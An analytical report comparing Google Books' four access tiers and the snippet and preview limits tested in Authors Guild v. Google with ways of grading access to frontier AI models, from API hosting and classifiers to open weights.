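# Google Books' four access tiers as a template for graded access to frontier AI models

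## How Google Books grades access, and how AI models are opened

Google Books is a search service for the text of printed books. Google announced it in 2004 and, by its own count, had scanned more than 40 million titles by October 2019. Readers can search nearly all of that text but read only part of it. Depending on the book, the site shows every page, a selection of pages, a few strips of text around the search term, or only a description. These four levels are a compromise between readers, who want to see everything, and rights holders, who want to sell the book.

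The companies that train the most capable AI models ("frontier" models) face a problem similar to Google Books'. They want people to use their models, and often want researchers to study them, without giving away the model itself or its more dangerous abilities. Most of them already grade access in some way. Nobody appears to have published a proposal that applies all four Google Books tiers to AI, so this report treats the comparison as an open question, and there are decent reasons to expect parts of it to fail.

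### What puts a book in each tier

Google gets books in two ways, as the 2013 court ruling excerpted in *Authors Guilds v. Google* (2014) explains. Publishers and other rights holders supply books, with permission, through the Partner Program. Through the Library Project, Google scans books from large libraries, including several university libraries, the Library of Congress and the New York Public Library, mostly without the rights holders' permission.

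A book goes into full view, where anyone can read all of it, if its copyright has expired or if the publisher or author has asked Google to open it. Google offers a PDF to download and print only when the book is in the public domain, so a publisher can let anyone read every page on the site without giving away the file. Google is cautious about deciding that a copyright has expired. In 2011, for readers in the United States, it treated every book published after 1922 as protected, except works that never had a copyright, such as the US government's own books. For readers elsewhere, it applied local law. When it wasn't sure, it used snippet view.

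Limited preview requires the rights holder's permission. The publisher chooses how much of the book to show readers, from 20% to 100%, and Google disables printing, copying and saving on those pages. Google also tracks how many pages each reader has viewed.

Snippet view is for books that are or may be in copyright and whose owners have not given permission. A search shows at most three strips of text, each about an eighth of a page, and Google promises that nobody will see a full page of such a book unless the owner agrees. According to Asterisk's *The Internet promised easy access to every book ever written*, the vast majority of the scanned books are still in copyright but out of print, and can be seen only as snippets.

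The last tier, no preview, depends partly on the kind of book. *From the mail bag* (2006), a Google blog post explaining the four views, uses dictionaries as the example. Readers see basic bibliographic details but none of the text, though if Google has scanned the book they can still find out whether a given word occurs in it. Google presumably withholds the text because someone who opens a dictionary wants one entry, and a snippet would often contain all of it. Limiting the amount of text shown therefore hardly protects a dictionary, although it works well enough for a novel.

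A book can change tiers. Google invites owners to claim a book and show more of it, and they can also exclude a title at any time, for any reason. The tier depends on the book's legal status, permission and kind, not on who is reading, so a professor and a schoolchild in the same country find a given book in the same tier.

Google Books has changed its access labels but still sorts books in much the same way. The 2006 post used Full View, Limited Preview, Snippet View and No Preview Available. Google's Library Project pages from 2011 used "Sample Pages View" and "Full Book View". By 2019, Iowa State University's *3.14 Google Books*, a chapter in a library-skills textbook, listed Read, Preview, Snippet view and No Preview. Google's newer interface uses "Read" and "Preview".

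### What a developer can open

A model's weights seem to be the AI counterpart of a book's text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters with which a model processes inputs and generates outputs. In practice they are a very large file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, copy it and train it further. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but the term is imprecise because most come without their training code and data, and some carry restrictive licences.

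The alternative is hosted access, in which the weights stay on the developer's servers. Users reach the model through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send it requests. Hosting lets the developer put other software between the user and the model. One important example is the classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those of a given kind, such as requests for help with a nerve agent. Users of a hosted model may find ways around the classifier, but they can't switch it off, whereas someone who has downloaded the weights can choose not to run it.

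Bengio and colleagues lay out the options between no release and full publication roughly as follows, with examples from 2025 or earlier.

| How the developer opens the model | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| App or website | Make requests and receive the results | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send requests from other programs | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
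| API with fine-tuning | Also train the hosted model further for a particular need | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable weights | Run and alter the model on any suitable computer | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, training data and code | Also repeat the training, sometimes under a licence that restricts use | BLOOM (BigScience) |

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) set out an earlier scale with six levels. One level, staged release, describes the timing of access more than the amount, because the developer opens the model gradually over weeks or months. Solaiman also treats gating, the choice of who gets any access, as a decision that a developer can combine with an app, an API or a download. Gating works better with a hosted model, where the developer can close an account, than with a download, which a recipient can pass on.

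The ends of this ladder match the Google Books tiers, but the middle fits less well. A reader can enjoy a fifth of a novel, but a fifth of a weights file generally won't run. No rung has the developer publish a fifth of the weights, and it's hard to see who would want that. The middle rungs instead grade what people may do with a whole model whose weights they never receive.

The step from an API to a download is also much bigger than the others. A developer that offers a model through an API can monitor its use and withdraw access. After a download it can do neither, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists both limits among the defining properties of open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues add that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but motivated users will find another copy. Google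 Books has a similar divide within full view, between copyrighted books that everyone can read on the site and public-domain PDFs that everyone can download and keep.

### Information and tools

The main theoretical objection to the template comes from a chapter that is not about Google Books. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues that a model is both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect, copy and share, and a tool that, on the right computer, can finish an essay or sort social media posts by their politics. A developer can therefore hand over the information or only let people use the tool, much as a keycard opens certain rooms of a building. Shevlane calls the second option "structured access". The user can work with the model but doesn't learn enough to rebuild it or make a modified version.

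Shevlane argues that sharing only part of the information works well for facts. A patient, for example, can disclose one item in a medical record and keep the rest private. But it works badly for "how to" knowledge, such as a weapon design or a piece of software, because good and bad uses require the same knowledge. Shevlane sees "no sweet spot" where someone knows enough to use the technology but not enough to misuse it.

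Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from researchers at Microsoft. They worried that its replies were often offensive, so they published the model but held back the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users then either got no text or found a substitute for the missing code online and had the full chatbot, offensive replies included. Shevlane allows that people determined enough to look for the code might, on average, be more responsible, but this is still a very blunt filter. OpenAI's decision in 2019 to publish the smaller versions of its GPT-2 language model first had a related defect, since the smaller versions were worse at nearly everything, not just at writing fake news.

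Anyone who shares information, factual or practical, also can't take it back, and the recipient can pass it on. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* connects the first problem to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they are apparent. A developer that hosts its model can partly avoid this problem, because it can narrow or withdraw access when something goes wrong.

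Probably little of the template survives this for model weights. More of it survives for hosted models, because part of Google Books already lets readers use a whole book without receiving it. When a reader searches for a phrase, Google's computers check it against the full text and return three strips of text, or only confirmation that the phrase occurs. In this respect, snippet view and no preview are closer to a hosted model than full view is, even though they show less.

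The same objection applies to a model's answers, which are themselves information. If an answer explains how to do something dangerous, the user keeps it and can pass it on. Limiting the number of answers runs into the dictionary problem, because one answer, like one entry, may be all that the person wanted. Shevlane lists query quotas both as a control on how people use a model and as a check on people who collect its outputs to train a copy. Quotas seem better suited to the second purpose, since they do very little to prevent a single harmful answer. To prevent that, the developer has to look at what the user is asking for, and why. OpenAI's early rules for its GPT-3 models, which Shevlane describes, worked this way. They treated extracting keywords from a passage as generally safe, banned spam, and left social media posts to case-by-case review. Google Books has no such rules and hasn't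 needed them, because the harm it guards against is a lost sale.

"No sweet spot" may also be too strong as a general claim. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, and Shevlane mentions something similar as a possible control. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can be ten times more effective against malicious retraining than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. The resulting model is like a book whose publisher removed a chapter before printing. Filtering seems most promising where the dangerous knowledge can be separated from the rest, as some of virology perhaps can. It seems much less promising for the skill of finding software flaws, which defenders and attackers both need.

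Shevlane takes seriously the drawback that lending puts the lender in charge. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that free copies wouldn't distribute this power anyway, since each user would be free to use the technology but have no say over how others use it. That is a fair point about what "democratization" means, but it leaves the developer in charge until somebody else sets the rules. Google has less control over access to books, because copyright law and the rights holders largely decide which tier a book belongs in, whereas an AI developer usually both owns the model and decides who can use it.

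### Five questions for the cases

Google Books is distinctive in limiting how much of a protected work each person sees. Existing tiered schemes for AI use other criteria. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) has tiers for learning, exploration and frontier work, and would put regulators rather than developers in charge of them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would make the openness of a model's weights depend on demonstrated safety and on the risks in context. Whether the Google Books approach can be applied to AI models depends on the answers to five questions, which apply to both books and models.

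- What does the limit protect, and from what harm? Google Books protects the sale of books. An AI developer may want to protect a trade secret, or to protect the public from a cyberattack, and a limit that suits one may be useless for the other.
- What does the operator count? It could be pages, strips of text or requests. Some controls count nothing and look only at content.
- Do the permitted pieces add up to a substitute for the whole? In 2015 a US appeals court put this question to snippet view. As the U.S. Copyright Office summarises the ruling, the court found a collection of snippets too "cumbersome, disjointed, and incomplete" to be likely to replace the purchase of the book.
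- Do extra identities defeat the limit? A fixed limit is the same for everyone, so a second account or computer reveals nothing more. A per-user limit starts again from zero with each new account.
- Can the operator withdraw access, and what does the user still have afterwards? Google can move a book down to no preview, but it can't recall a PDF that a reader has already saved.

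## Snippet view: the limits tested in Authors Guild v. Google

Authors sued Google over snippet view in September 2005, and the case ran for more than ten years. The plaintiffs were the Authors Guild and three writers whose books Google had scanned without permission: Jim Bouton (*Ball Four*), Betty Miles (*The Trouble with Thirteen*) and Joseph Goulden (*The Superlawyers*). Google won before Judge Denny Chin in 2013 and before the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, in October 2015. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016. To show that snippets revealed too much, the plaintiffs' lawyers had people try to extract the books despite Google's limits, and the court recorded how much text they obtained.

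Google's defence was fair use, the rule in US law that allows some copying without the owner's permission. A court weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. The Second Circuit accepted Google's copying of every page of every book, because searching half a book can't reliably show whether a word occurs in it. The judges cared more about how much of the text the public could see and whether that could replace the book.

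### Eight strips to a page

A search in Google Books first returns a list of the books that contain the term, with the number of times it occurs in each. The reader can then open a book's page and see the term in context. In the Second Circuit's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc* (2015), Judge Pierre Leval described the limits on that view:

- Google divides each page of an ordinary book into eight horizontal strips that don't overlap. On a page of 24 lines, a strip is three lines.
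- A search shows at most three strips from a book and at most one from any page, where the term first occurs.
- The same term always brings up the same three strips, however often people search for it and from however many computers.
- Google permanently blocks one strip on every page and one whole page in every ten.
- Google shows no strips at all from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems.
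- Since 2005, rights holders have been able to take a book out of snippet view with an online form, although they have to know about the scan and ask.

Google's *Brief for Appellee* (2014) explains that the fixed position of the strips prevents readers from using successive searches to read a whole book. If each strip were centred on the search term, a reader could search for the last words of one strip, see the next few lines, and continue through the book. With fixed strips, a search for the last word of a strip brings up the same strip again, or one somewhere else in the book. The brief adds that Google had further restrictions against automated downloading, but doesn't describe them.

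The cap's obvious weakness is that it applies to each search term and not to each reader, so a patient reader can see far more than three strips. *Ball Four* mentions a player called Steve Hovley 34 times, and a search for his name shows three of those places. A search for a different word shows up to three more. The Authors Guild's *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2014) pointed out that even small changes to a search bring up different text, and that Google suggests further terms to try.

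### How much a searcher can get

A 300-page book shows what these rules allow.

| Part of the book | Strips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole book | 2,400 | 100% |
| The 30 blocked pages | 240 | 10% |
| One blocked strip on each of the other 270 pages | 270 | 11.25% |
| Never blocked | 1,890 | 78.75% |
| Shown by one search | 3 | 0.125% |

The court rounded the blocked share to about 22%, and the authors described the other 78% as open to display. The important figure in the case turned out to be 16%. To see that much of this book, a searcher needs 384 strips. At three strips a search, that takes at least 128 searches, and more if any strips repeat. At a minute each, 128 searches would take a little over two hours.

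Real searches reveal less than that. A search for a common word shows strips from only three of the many pages where it occurs, so anyone who wants a particular strip needs a word that is rare in the rest of the book. A continuous passage is even harder to get. Each term shows at most one strip per page, so reading the seven open strips on a single page takes at least seven different terms, and one strip will still be missing.

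The plaintiffs' lawyers hired researchers to search the three authors' books for weeks. According to the Second Circuit, the researchers uncovered less than 16% of any book, and the strips they collected were usually scattered rather than consecutive. The Authors Guild gave the court counts of the text displayed, probably from the same exercise: 222 different strips (about 11,600 words) from *Ball Four*, 220 (about 9,700 words) from *The Superlawyers*, and 61 (about 1,800 words) from *The Trouble with Thirteen*.

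This is decent evidence about people who don't have the book, but it doesn't establish a ceiling. Someone with a printed copy could pick a distinctive word from each strip and get much further, perhaps close to the full 78.75%. Judge Chin considered such an "attacker" in his 2013 ruling and wasn't worried, because this person would end up with a patchwork of a book they already had. That seems right, since anyone who owns the book and wants a pirate copy can scan it and get the missing pages too.

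Leval called the permanent block on 22% of the text "by no means the most important" obstacle. This is surely true for ordinary searchers, since the other rules stop them long before they have seen all the unblocked text. But the other rules mostly slow extraction, and only the permanent block is certain to hold against someone who has unlimited time or a program that gets past the restrictions on automated searching.

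### Why the order of the text mattered

Leval thought that even the 16% figure exaggerated what the searchers had obtained. His example was a search tool that revealed every word of a book, but in alphabetical order, which would be almost useless as a substitute for the book. The percentage matters, but "the manner and order" in which the words appear matter at least as much.

Google's strips are less scrambled than that, but they have some of the same effect. Google divides the page by line rather than by sentence or paragraph, so a strip often begins and ends mid-thought. If an author discusses something for a whole page, a search for it will usually show only one strip of that discussion. Leval contrasted snippets with telephone ringtones, which an earlier court had viewed less favorably. A ringtone is also a short excerpt, but the seller picks the best-loved seconds of the song, while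 nobody picks a snippet's lines for their quality.

The number of words copied does not by itself decide whether a use is fair. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had printed only about 300 words from Gerald Ford's memoir, because those words were the heart of the book. In the Google case, the authors' researchers extracted nearly forty times as many words from *Ball Four*, but the authors still lost.

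The Second Circuit expressly left open how it would rule on a tool that revealed "a coherent block amounting to 16% of a book". In the 300-page example, such a block would be 48 consecutive pages, enough for a chapter or two. Snippet view can't produce one because every page has a gap and about five of the 48 pages would be missing entirely, so the judges didn't need to decide the question. The ruling is therefore not general permission to show 16% of a work. The question has become less hypothetical now that researchers have recovered long runs of text from AI models.

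The court also reasoned that a book costs little compared with the labour of collecting hundreds of random fragments of it, so hardly anyone would bother. This is a good argument for a twenty-dollar book, but it gets weaker as the protected material becomes more valuable or searching takes less labour. Both can happen while the limit stays the same.

The evidence on sales was thin on both sides. Google said that the plaintiffs hadn't identified a single sale lost to Google Books. The Authors Guild's *Reply Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2014) answered that Google hadn't identified a single sale gained, and that its own expert had done no empirical analysis of sales. Judge Chin had nonetheless been sure that Google Books improved sales. Leval's reasoning is safer because it doesn't depend on Google Books improving sales. He accepted that authors would lose some sales because of snippets,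 and held that only a meaningful or significant effect on the market would count against Google.

The authors also argued that Google had ruined a market in which search engines would have paid for licences to index books and show excerpts. The court replied that the licences they cited allowed far more reading than snippets do, as did the settlement with Google that Judge Chin had rejected in 2011.

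### A limit that ignores the searcher

Google needs only the book and the search term to decide which snippets to show. For this purpose, it doesn't have to identify readers, recognize them when they return, or record what they have looked up or seen. Readers don't have to open an account or prove anything.

This makes snippet view a fixed limit. A group of people can reach only what one patient person could reach alone, though they can do it faster. If 128 people each ran one well-chosen search, they could collect the 384 strips in a minute instead of two hours.

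The blocked strips also have to be the same for every reader, so that readers can't recover the missing text by comparing screens. If Google instead hid a randomly chosen strip on each page from each reader, any one reader would see no more than now, but two readers together would have the whole page seven times out of eight.

The drawback is that a fixed limit makes no exceptions, even for a historian with an excellent reason to read a blocked strip. Google can be this rigid because the strip is available elsewhere. Each book's page often links to shops that sell the book and libraries that hold it. A fixed limit would be much harsher if the restricted service were the only source.

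It also helps that a book is finite and doesn't change, so Google can list every strip in advance and decide once which ones nobody will see. A hosted AI model generates a new answer to each request, so its developer has no such list.

### When one strip is enough

This arithmetic assumes that a reader wants many strips, preferably in order, which isn't true of someone using a dictionary. If each dictionary entry fitted into a single strip and Google applied its usual rules, about 79% of the entries would remain viewable, and neither the cap of three strips nor the scattering would hinder the reader.

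The Second Circuit described the books excluded from snippet view as those for which one snippet is likely to satisfy the searcher's present need. Google's lawyers spoke of works that come in short "chunks", and Judge Chin mentioned books of haiku. The smallest useful piece of such a book is about the size of a snippet, so Google can protect the book only by showing no snippets at all.

The Authors Guild treated this exclusion as a concession. Its lawyers argued that people look up specific information in books at least as often as they read them from cover to cover, especially in non-fiction, which made up most of the scanned books. For such a reader, the heart of the book is whatever they searched for. By this reasoning, a biography has the same problem as a dictionary, though less often. The Guild also asked why Google should decide which kinds of book were at risk.

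The authors' best argument against the snippet rules was probably that a snippet can replace a sale, and Leval conceded part of it. He gave the example of a student who needs to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. A search for "Roosevelt polio" leads to a snippet from page 31 of a 1981 biography, which gives the year as 1921. The student no longer needs the book, and the author may have lost a sale. But copyright protects an author's expression of a fact, not the fact itself, so the student has taken nothing the author owned. Leval thought one snippet would rarely satisfy a reader who wanted the author's prose.

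This reply is convincing as copyright law, but it doesn't apply to an operator that wants to keep a fact from spreading. If the operator is withholding one missing step in the production of a toxin, the loss the court was willing to overlook is the whole harm. Sorting by kind of book doesn't help much either, because an otherwise harmless textbook can contain a dangerous paragraph.

To avoid showing too much, Google could have shown no snippets for any book. The plaintiffs pointed out that this was feasible, since HathiTrust, a digital library that Google's partner libraries had built from their copies of the scans, let people search protected books without displaying any of the text. Leval replied with the example of a reader who is looking for books on Einstein's theories and finds one that mentions "Einstein" 39 times. A snippet might reveal that Einstein is the author's cat, whereas the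 count alone would send the reader to the library for nothing. By showing a few lines, snippet view gives readers useful information that the "no preview" tier can't.

### The scans behind the snippets

The snippet rules don't restrict someone who obtains the files. Google keeps multiple copies of its complete book scans on its servers and on backup tapes. It told the court that it needed the original images because better software would later extract more accurate text from them. The partner libraries had also downloaded at least 2.7 million digital copies of their own books.

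The plaintiffs thought this storage was the greater danger. They noted that Google had warned its investors about possible security breaches, and that prosecutors had charged an activist in 2011 with downloading more than 4.8 million journal articles through a network closet at MIT, intending to release them. Google had claimed at one point that the scans were on computers not connected to the public internet, but the sworn statement it relied on said only that the servers were "not publicly accessible", which the Authors Guild observed is far from being offline.

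Leval wrote that if Google had carelessly exposed the books to theft, this might well have defeated its claim of fair use, even though Google never meant the public to have the files. But he rejected the objection on the evidence. Google protected the scans with the same systems it used for its own confidential information, the plaintiffs' own security expert had praised those systems, and nobody had identified a theft from Google Books. He also found it speculative, on this record, that a library would be careless with its copies.

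The court considered how likely a theft was, and the Authors Guild wanted it to consider how much harm one would do as well. The Guild quoted a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, who had weighed both in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A leak of millions of books would be permanent, and ten years without a known theft is only modest evidence about a rare event of that size. Still, the Guild had the chance to show a specific weakness in Google's security and didn't.

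Leval limited the ruling to Google's existing system, approving snippet view "at least as presently structured by Google" and repeating the qualification in several places. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2015), which asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, the Authors Guild complained that the decision therefore rested on how much text Google was "currently choosing to display". It also warned that imitators would build similar databases without Google's security.

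Both complaints have some merit, because the court didn't order Google to keep its limits. But the 2015 ruling covers only the version of snippet view that the court reviewed. If Google doubled the size of the snippets or let their positions on the page shift, it could no longer rely on that ruling for the new version, and the authors could sue again.

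## Limited preview: counting what each reader has seen

Snippet view treats every searcher alike, so Google doesn't need to know who is searching. Limited preview shows whole pages, often several in a row. To limit how much each reader sees, Google must recognize returning readers and remember which pages they have already opened.

### What the publisher sets and what Google counts

A publisher that joins the preview programme gives Google the complete book as a digital file. Google indexes all the text, so a search can find the book through a word on a page outside the share the publisher has opened for preview.

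Some publishers choose a high setting, which readers can find hard to distinguish from a broken limit. In 2005 the blogger Steve Rubel announced that he had "hacked" the service, because he could read about 70% of the short chapters in O'Reilly's guides for programmers by going back to the table of contents after each one. Search Engine Watch's *Google Book Search "Hack" Just Normal Operation* said that O'Reilly had probably set its books to 70%.

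In May 2005, Gary Price opened about 50 pages of a book on newspapers before he got a message that he had reached his "viewing limit for this book", as he described in Search Engine Watch's *SafeSearch Doesn’t Work On Google Print*. He could still return to those pages, so Google was evidently recording which pages he had opened and not just how many. Price also pointed out that readers could take screenshots. The ban on printing and copying is therefore a fairly weak protection, and Google has to rely mainly on the page limit.

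Google has changed how it recognizes readers at least twice. In early 2005 it relied on cookies, data that a website stores in a browser to recognize it later. By May 2005 it also required readers to log in for some pages. Google (2009) stated in its September 2009 privacy policy that it enforced page limits with cookies and IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, not account information. Google's *Privacy Policy for Books* (2011), in place by October 2011, omits the remark about account information. The policy is still posted and mentions page-view limits on "some book previews" without specifying which.

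Google doesn't explain in these policies how it combines the signals, for instance when a new cookie arrives from a familiar address. It also doesn't disclose when a reader's count resets. If the count reset every month, a reader with a 20% allowance could finish a book in five months without pretending to be anyone else. Google has a good reason to withhold these details, since they would help people evade the limit, but outsiders can't judge how strong the limit is without them.

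### How Greg Duffy read whole books

Greg Duffy, a college student in Texas, bypassed the cookie-based limit in early 2005, when the service was still called Google Print. The Institute for the Future of the Book's *baking google's cookies* preserves his explanation. Each cookie gave access to a limited number of pages per book. Google had apparently expected people to get around this with new cookies, since a new cookie couldn't be used to search inside books until it was about a day old.

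Duffy wrote a program that collected cookies in advance:

1. One part of the program kept asking Google for new cookies and held them in a queue until they were old enough to search. Duffy called this "baking" them.
2. To get page 100, the program searched for that page. If this failed, it searched for page 99 and followed the link to the next page, and then tried other pages nearby.
3. When a cookie reached its limit, the program replaced it with the next one in the queue.
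4. A later version assembled the pages into a PDF of the whole book.

The waiting period was a poor defence because many cookies can age at the same time. A hundred cookies collected on Monday are all ready on Tuesday, so the reader waits only one day in total. After that, Duffy could open an entire book with one click.

The method was public by March 8, 2005, when *Hacking Google Print* (Brett_Tabke, 2005) pointed other webmasters to what seems to be Duffy's own write-up. Another forum member guessed that Google's measures were "probably just to keep the publishers happy". This cynical guess had some basis, since Google itself describes the page limits as a way of meeting its contracts with rights holders. Duffy's site drew more than 10,000 visits, then vanished from Google's search results and returned shortly after Google fixed the hole. A Google representative denied that the two events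 were connected.

The details of the fix are unclear. Price thought the new log-in requirement might be a response to Duffy. In August 2005 an anonymous Slashdot commenter reported that certain pages no longer appeared for anyone, whatever their cookies. The comment is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, those pages were under a fixed limit like the one in snippet view, whereas a log-in only makes each extra identity harder to obtain.

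Later in 2005, Search Engine Watch knew of no complete bypass since Google introduced the log-in system. Perhaps nobody had found one, or perhaps those who had publicized it less than Duffy did. A log-in helps because Google can keep one count for each account across browsers. But people can open several accounts, so the protection depends on what Google requires to open one. AI companies that limit use by account face the same problem when customers open fraudulent accounts.

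Google can identify buyers more easily than preview readers. Buyers want Google to recognize them so they can open their books, but readers who have used up a preview would rather not be recognized.

### The preview rules in the 2008 settlement

The publisher programme covers only books whose publishers have joined it. In October 2008, Google, the Authors Guild and the Association of American Publishers proposed a settlement of their lawsuits that would have extended previews to millions of other books. The copyright lawyer Jonathan Band explained in LLRX's *A Guide for the Perplexed* that the default previews were for books still in copyright but no longer commercially available. Google estimated that these made up about 70% of all published books. Books still on sale would have lost even their snippets unless the copyright owner agreed to show them.

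The Authors Guild's *Settlement Agreement* (2008) set different defaults for different kinds of book. The percentages exclude the index and the pages at the front, such as the table of contents.

| Kind of book | Most that one reader could see | Further rules |
|---|---|---|
| Most non-fiction | 20%, depending on what the reader opens | At most five adjacent pages at a time, with at least two blocked pages on either side |
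| Fiction | 20%, depending on what the reader opens | At most 5% of the book or fifteen pages at a time, whichever is less; the last 5%, or at least the last fifteen pages, blocked |
| Dictionaries, encyclopedias, drug guides, test preparation guides and similar works | 10%, the same pages for everyone | Google would choose the pages unless the owner had a way to do so |
| Poetry collections, short stories, anthologies of fiction or drama, solutions manuals | Nothing | None |

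A reader could have opened 60 pages of a 300-page history, in twelve runs of five pages. In a novel of the same length, the 60 pages could have come in four runs of fifteen, with none from the last fifteen pages. The longer runs presumably gave readers time to get interested in the story, and the missing ending gave them a reason to buy the book.

The fixed preview for dictionaries makes sense too, because someone who looks up one word a week might take years to reach a per-user limit of 20%. If everyone could see only the same 10%, no reader would have access to most of the entries.

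Owners could have raised the default percentages, switched off the preview, or chosen a "continuous" preview of 10% without the limit on adjacent pages. The agreement also provided for experiments in which Google would show a random sample of up to 5% of the books in some categories under a different preview setting and compare sales. These experiments could have produced the sales evidence that both sides lacked when they later argued over snippets.

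Google would have counted pages toward the 20% limit by "access point", meaning a computer as far as Google could recognize it from a cookie, an IP address or a similar signal. This is only a rough substitute for counting people. Everyone who used the same library computer would have shared one allowance, so one visitor could have used up a book's preview for the rest. Someone with computers at home and at work would have had two allowances.

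### One book, five identities

Suppose a 300-page book has a 20% preview, or 60 pages. If each identity can open a different 60 pages, five identities are enough to read the whole book. If every identity gets the same 60 pages, using more identities reveals no more of the book.

The settlement combined the two kinds of limit. Google would have kept at least 5% of a book's pages closed to everyone in any preview, unless the owner opened the whole book. In general, if each identity may see a share *s* of a book and a share *b* is closed to everyone, then *k* identities can see at most *ks* or 1 − *b*, whichever is smaller. With *s* at 20% and *b* at 5%, one identity can see 60 pages of a 300-page book, four can see 240, and five reach the ceiling of 285.

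This assumes that the identities divide the work. If each opened a random 20% of the pages, their selections would overlap, and five identities would cover only about 67% of a book with no closed pages (1 − 0.8⁵). But one person who controls all the identities can easily divide the work. Duffy's program used each new cookie to fetch pages it didn't have yet.

The difficulty and expense of getting another identity matter more than the exact percentage of a book each reader can see. If a book costs $20 and a reader needs five identities to copy it, each identity has to take more than $4 worth of money or effort before buying the book becomes the better option. The limit would have been even weaker under the settlement, because Google would have counted pages separately for each book. The same five computers could have copied a second book, and then the rest of the collection. Halving the allowance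 to 10% would only have raised the number of computers needed from five to ten.

Even with these problems, a per-user limit is much better for honest readers than opening the same pages to everyone. Someone who needs page 212 can open it unless it's one of the few pages closed to everyone or they've used up their allowance. If Google instead opened a fixed 20% of pages, chosen without regard to what this reader wanted, page 212 would have only a one in five chance of being among them.

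A fixed limit also weakens if the closed pages change. The settlement allowed Google to change the list of closed pages, and required only reasonable efforts to keep it stable for at least 90 days. A reader who had collected the 285 open pages could have come back after a change and collected some or all of the missing 15. Snippet view avoids this problem because its blocked strips are permanent.

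### Why the judge rejected the settlement

The parties amended the settlement in November 2009, after hundreds of objections. Judge Chin rejected the amended version in March 2011, writing in *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc* that it "would simply go too far" (Chin, 2011). By then about 6,800 class members had opted out, and most of the roughly 500 submissions to the court opposed the deal.

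Chin's main reason was that the settlement covered much more than the lawsuit did. In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of a large group, and a settlement can end the claims of group members who never took part. The authors had sued over scanning and snippets. The settlement would also have let Google sell complete books, and Google's lawyer acknowledged that the company wouldn't have tried to defend such sales as fair use. Chin held that a class action couldn't release Google from liability for future conduct so far outside the original dispute. The law professor James Grimmelmann, in The Laboratorium's *Inside Judge Chin's Opinion* (2011), read this as the basis of the ruling and noted that the legal analysis behind it takes up perhaps five of the opinion's 48 pages.

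Chin was also troubled that owners of out-of-print books would grant Google a licence by staying silent. People who ignore an ordinary class action give up claims about past harm, but these owners would have given up some control over future uses of their work. He thought the arrangement might give Google a monopoly over books whose owners never came forward, and suggested that the parties ask owners to opt in instead.

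Chin's reasons for rejecting the deal did not include the size of the 20% limit or the risk that readers might evade it, so we can learn very little from his ruling about whether the preview rules would have worked. The publisher programme already had the consent he wanted, and it continued.

### A record of what people read

To limit how much each reader sees, Google has to record which pages the reader has opened, at least for a while. That record can be sensitive if, for instance, the book is about bankruptcy or a disease. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Privacy Recommendations for the Google Book Search Settlement* (2009) pointed out that 48 US states had laws protecting library records. Libraries and bookshops keep their records separately, and none of them knows which pages a customer read. Under the settlement, Google would have had page-level records for millions of books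 in one place, and could have combined them with what it knew from its other services. The Center expected governments to take an interest in these records.

It still wanted the court to approve the settlement, but with privacy commitments that the court would supervise. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), another advocacy group, wanted the court to reject it. EPIC's president, Marc Rotenberg, warned Chin that library and university users of Google's collection would be "uniquely tagged and tracked", according to EPIC's *Google Books Settlement and Privacy*. The Federal Trade Commission's head of consumer protection was milder, urging Google to limit secondary uses of the data.

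Google replied in its 2009 policy by promising that readers wouldn't need an account to view free pages or use the terminals planned for public libraries. The registry that was to pay authors and publishers would ordinarily receive only aggregate figures. If the police or a party to a lawsuit demanded someone's reading records, Google would try, where the law allowed, to notify that person in time to challenge the demand. It would also invoke any special legal protection for book records.

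These promises were useful, though Chin observed that they were "voluntary undertakings only". He called the privacy concerns "real" and thought the parties could add more protection, but he didn't consider privacy a sufficient reason to reject the settlement. Because the settlement failed, the court supervision that the Center for Democracy and Technology had proposed never happened, and the commitments remained company policy, which Google could revise. By December 2010, Google was storing the last five pages viewed in each book with the user's account, to keep the user's place across devices. For security monitoring, it was also storing which pages were viewed.

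The most protective of these promises also weakened the page limit. If readers don't need an account, Google has to recognize them by cookie and IP address, and Duffy had already shown that a cookie is weak evidence of who is reading. Requiring a verified name would have made extra identities much harder to get, but it would have attached that name to every page the reader opened. Deleting the records quickly would protect readers better, but each deletion would restore their full allowance. The fixed preview planned for dictionaries avoided the conflict, because Google could have enforced it without recording who had read what.

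## Whole books recovered from language models

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California compared Anthropic's output filters to the limits on snippet view. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, had sued the company for copying their books to train its Claude models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, Alsup held that the training was fair use but that Anthropic's library of pirated books was not.

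Alsup wrote that Claude's users never interact with the model directly, but through software that Anthropic had put in place to filter their requests and the model's answers so that no infringing text reached them. He called this "akin to the limits Google imposed" on how many snippets of a book any one user could see, which kept people from using the search tool to read books.

Only limited preview counts what each user has seen, so snippet view doesn't quite work that way. The mistake probably didn't harm the argument, because a filter that stops recited text for every user is more like a fixed limit than a per-user one.

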